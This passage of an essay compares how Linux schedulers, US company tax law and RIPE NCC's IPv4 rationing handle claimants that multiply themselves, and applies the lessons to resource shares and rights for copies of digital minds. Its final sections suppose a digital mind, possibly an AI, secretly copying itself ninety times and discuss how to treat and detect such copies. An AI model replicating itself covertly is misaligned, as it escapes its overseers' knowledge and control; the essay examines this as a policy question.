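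Piggin (2003), in *Nick's scheduler policy v7*, proposed changes to the scheduler and printed the code he wanted to replace. It worked as follows:

1. When a process forked, the new process took half of the ticks that its parent had left, and the parent kept the other half. If the number was odd, the new process got the extra tick.
2. If the parent had only one tick left, the new process took it and the parent's turn ended.
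3. If the new process finished before it had used up its first slice, the unused ticks went back to the parent.
4. Once the new process had used up its first slice, it received full slices of its own.

According to a comment in the code, the slice is split so that "the total amount of pending timeslices in the system doesn't change", which makes the scheduling fairer. Piggin's replacement kept the split and the comment. The scheduler also gave priority to processes that spent much of their time waiting, and a new process inherited only half of its parent's credit for this. If the child then used the processor heavily, the parent also lost some credit when the child ended.

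Linux split a process's remaining ticks of processor time with its new copy, so the two shared a budget for a fraction of a second. *patch-2.4.5 linux/kernel/fork.c* (2001), which introduced the split to replace a rule that gave the new process all its parent's ticks, notes that it matters only in the first time slice. In the long run, ten busy processes got about ten times as much processor time as one.

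The refund also depended on an accurate record of who had created each thread. In *[BUG] scheduler* (2007), Satoru Takeuchi tested a program that created ten threads, which are strands of work inside one process. Linux recorded each thread's parent as the parent of the whole program, so unused ticks went to that parent process instead of the thread's creator. The creator's slice fell from 10 ticks to 5, 2 and then 1 as it made more threads, while the parent process, which had created none of them, gained time. Takeuchi suggested adding a separate record of the creator. Digital minds would also need separate records of ancestry and creator if an employer copied A, because a refund or bill based on ancestry alone would go to A instead of the employer.

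In 2010 Linux gained something closer to a permanent lineage budget. Galbraith (2010), in *sched*, responded to complaints that large jobs running many parallel processes made desktop computers sluggish. His change grouped processes by session, and new processes joined their parent's group. *Revisiting Linux CPU scheduling* (2024) explains that each terminal window usually starts its own session, so four processes in one window together get half of the processor and a single process in another window gets the other half. Users can get a larger share by opening another window, but this is a small problem on a personal computer because they would mostly be taking processor time from their own programs.

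### Companies with one owner

US tax law deals with the same trick by companies. Until 2018, a company paid 15 percent tax on its first $50,000 of profit and higher rates on most of the rest. An owner could have cut the tax on a business with $500,000 of profit from $170,000 to $75,000 by splitting it into ten equal companies. The law made companies under common control share one set of tax bands to prevent this. A single rate has since replaced the bands, but these groups still share other allowances, such as the amount of profit a company can hold back from shareholders without risking a penalty tax.

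The law groups companies by who controls them, regardless of how similar they are, so an owner gains nothing by making them slightly different. One test is whether a parent company owns at least 80 percent of another company. A parent with 79 percent escapes that test, but it must let somebody else own the other 21 percent, which costs more than opening a second window.

### Internet addresses in Europe

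RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and some neighbouring regions, had to ration its last large block of IPv4 addresses, the older type. The block held about 16.8 million addresses, and from September 2012 each account could receive at most 1,024 of them. Cobley's *RIPE NCC Members and Multiple LIR Accounts* explains that the limit was meant to leave some for newcomers and to stop a few organisations from taking everything. But one member could hold several accounts, and RIPE NCC's own analysis had warned that some would open more to get more addresses.

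By January 2016, 123 members, about 1 percent of the total, had opened extra accounts and received 609 of the 8,609 small blocks handed out, or 7 percent. BTW Media's *RIPE NCC's 2012 Last /8 Rule and the New Entrant* reports that one account held 21 blocks after its owner had opened, merged and closed several others. A mind could do much the same by copying itself, collecting the copies' shares and merging again.

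RIPE NCC first made extra accounts more expensive. From March 2015, a member that closed an account within a year had to pay the full annual fee. From July, members had to hold a block for two years before transferring it. Transfers fell, but members kept opening accounts. RIPE NCC (2015) set the charges for 2016 at €2,000 to open an account and €1,400 a year to keep it. Opening an account and keeping it for two years therefore cost €4,800, or about €4.70 per address, so an extra account was profitable whenever addresses sold for more than that.

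In November 2015 the RIPE NCC board suspended the opening of extra accounts, except for members that merged with or bought other members. Luck, in *Board Resolution to Suspend Creation of Multiple LIR Accounts*, immediately predicted that somebody could get around this by setting up a dozen companies, opening one account for each, and then having one company buy the others. In May 2016, members voted by 508 to 289 to allow extra accounts again. Schmidt explains that separate companies would have hidden who really held the addresses and could have affected how RIPE NCC was run, because each member has one vote, however many accounts it has open.

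The financial incentive remained, and the price of addresses kept rising. By late 2019, members had more than 5,500 extra accounts, over a fifth of the total. They rushed to open more as the pool ran low, and Wilhelm (2019) reports a record 788 new accounts in July. The pool ran out that November. According to GÉANT's *The RIPE NCC Has Run Out of IPv4 Addresses* (2019), the rationing had still provided addresses for many thousands of new networks.

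RIPE NCC now shares out returned addresses through a waiting list, with a limit of 256 per account. IPv4.Global, a company that trades in addresses, reports in *News from RIPE 84* that members with ten or more accounts held over half of the places on the list at the end of 2021 and about a quarter by the following spring. In June 2026, RIPE NCC (2026) counted 20,782 accounts and 20,056 members, so only 726 accounts were extra. The most likely reason for the small number is that another account now brings so few addresses, and the first applicant in the queue had already waited 441 days.

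### Where the likeness to minds fails

| System | What a group shares | Cost of one more member | Evasion that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux time slices | The parent's remaining ticks | Half of those ticks | Running many processes for a long time |
| Linux session groups | Processor time | Nothing | Starting another session |
| US company tax | Tax bands and other allowances | Setting up a company | Owning slightly too little to count |
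| RIPE NCC | One vote, but not addresses | €2,000, then €1,400 a year (2016) | Opening more accounts, or more companies |

Linux can halve a process's time or end the process without wronging it, because only the computer's users have interests at stake. Likewise, owners can merge away a shell company without wronging the company. The designers of these systems could therefore consider only the people behind each claimant. A society that did this with digital minds would treat A's lineage of 64 as one user running 64 processes. The lineage's total share might be fair to the other founders, but each of the 64 would have to live on 1.56 units.

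Applying the company-tax test to minds would be especially harmful. Under that test, an owner gets no extra allowance for a subsidiary it fully controls, which is uncontroversial for companies. If a copy's share likewise depended on its independence from its maker, a copy whose employer controlled its hardware, savings and choice of work would get nothing of its own, while a copy that had managed to break free would get a full share.

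RIPE NCC's decision to allow extra accounts may apply better to digital minds. Its members preferred visible accounts to a ban that would have pushed the same activity into separate companies. A complete ban on copying would similarly push copying into hiding, and the hidden copies would be minds that might need help.

### What to do with illegal copies

Suppose a digital mind secretly makes 90 copies of itself and somebody discovers them. Limiting the copies' political power, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, would be much milder than taking away their income, because a copy can live without a vote.

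The copies did nothing wrong by coming into existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that creating an artificial mind like us in every morally relevant way would not weaken our duties to it and would probably add to them. Many legal systems used to limit what children born outside marriage could inherit, partly to discourage their parents' behaviour. Most have since dropped these rules because the burden fell on the children.

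Whether a low income is a punishment for an illegal copy depends on how the society treats legal copies. Under a lineage budget, a legal copy of A also has to live on part of A's 100 units, so an illegal copy that does the same is not singled out. Under a permit system, a legal copy might get 50 units. If an illegal copy gets only 3, enough for an adequate life, it gets less only because its maker didn't obtain a permit. The copy would be just as poor if the society called its lower income a deterrent instead of a punishment.

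The maker's own share is the obvious first source of support for its copies. At 3 units each, A and its 90 copies need 273 units a year. A's budget supplies 100, and the nine other founders would have to give up about 19 units each to cover the rest. Dropping from 100 units to 3 would deter A from making the copies if it cared about its own comfort, but not if it wanted as many minds like itself as possible, because there would be 91 of them and its budget alone could support only 33.

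The society could avoid this by running the lineage more slowly. If the resources a mind needs for an adequate life fall in proportion to its speed, 91 minds could live on A's 100 units at a little over a third of normal speed. Each would experience about 134 days per calendar year. Nobody would have to end or pause a copy, and the other founders would not have to give up any resources. The copies would still earn less than faster workers and would struggle to keep up with friends who lived at normal speed.

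If a firm made the copies to take their income, the society could pay their full shares into accounts that the firm can't touch, and bar the firm from charging them more than the cost of running them. The firm would then gain nothing from the payments. This works less well when the copies share their maker's goals, because they might freely spend their shares on what their maker wants. Bostrom and Shulman expect copies to share their maker's goals when the maker is an AI whose goals don't refer to itself.

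How a society treats illegal copies also affects whether it finds them. A hidden copy is often the best witness to its own creation, but it has little reason to come forward if officials will pause it or cut its income. Suppose instead that a copy that reports itself gets 50 units a year and its maker pays the pool 60. A and its copy would together lose 10 units a year by staging a report. A maker with no money to lose could still profit this way, and the other founders would pay for the copy.
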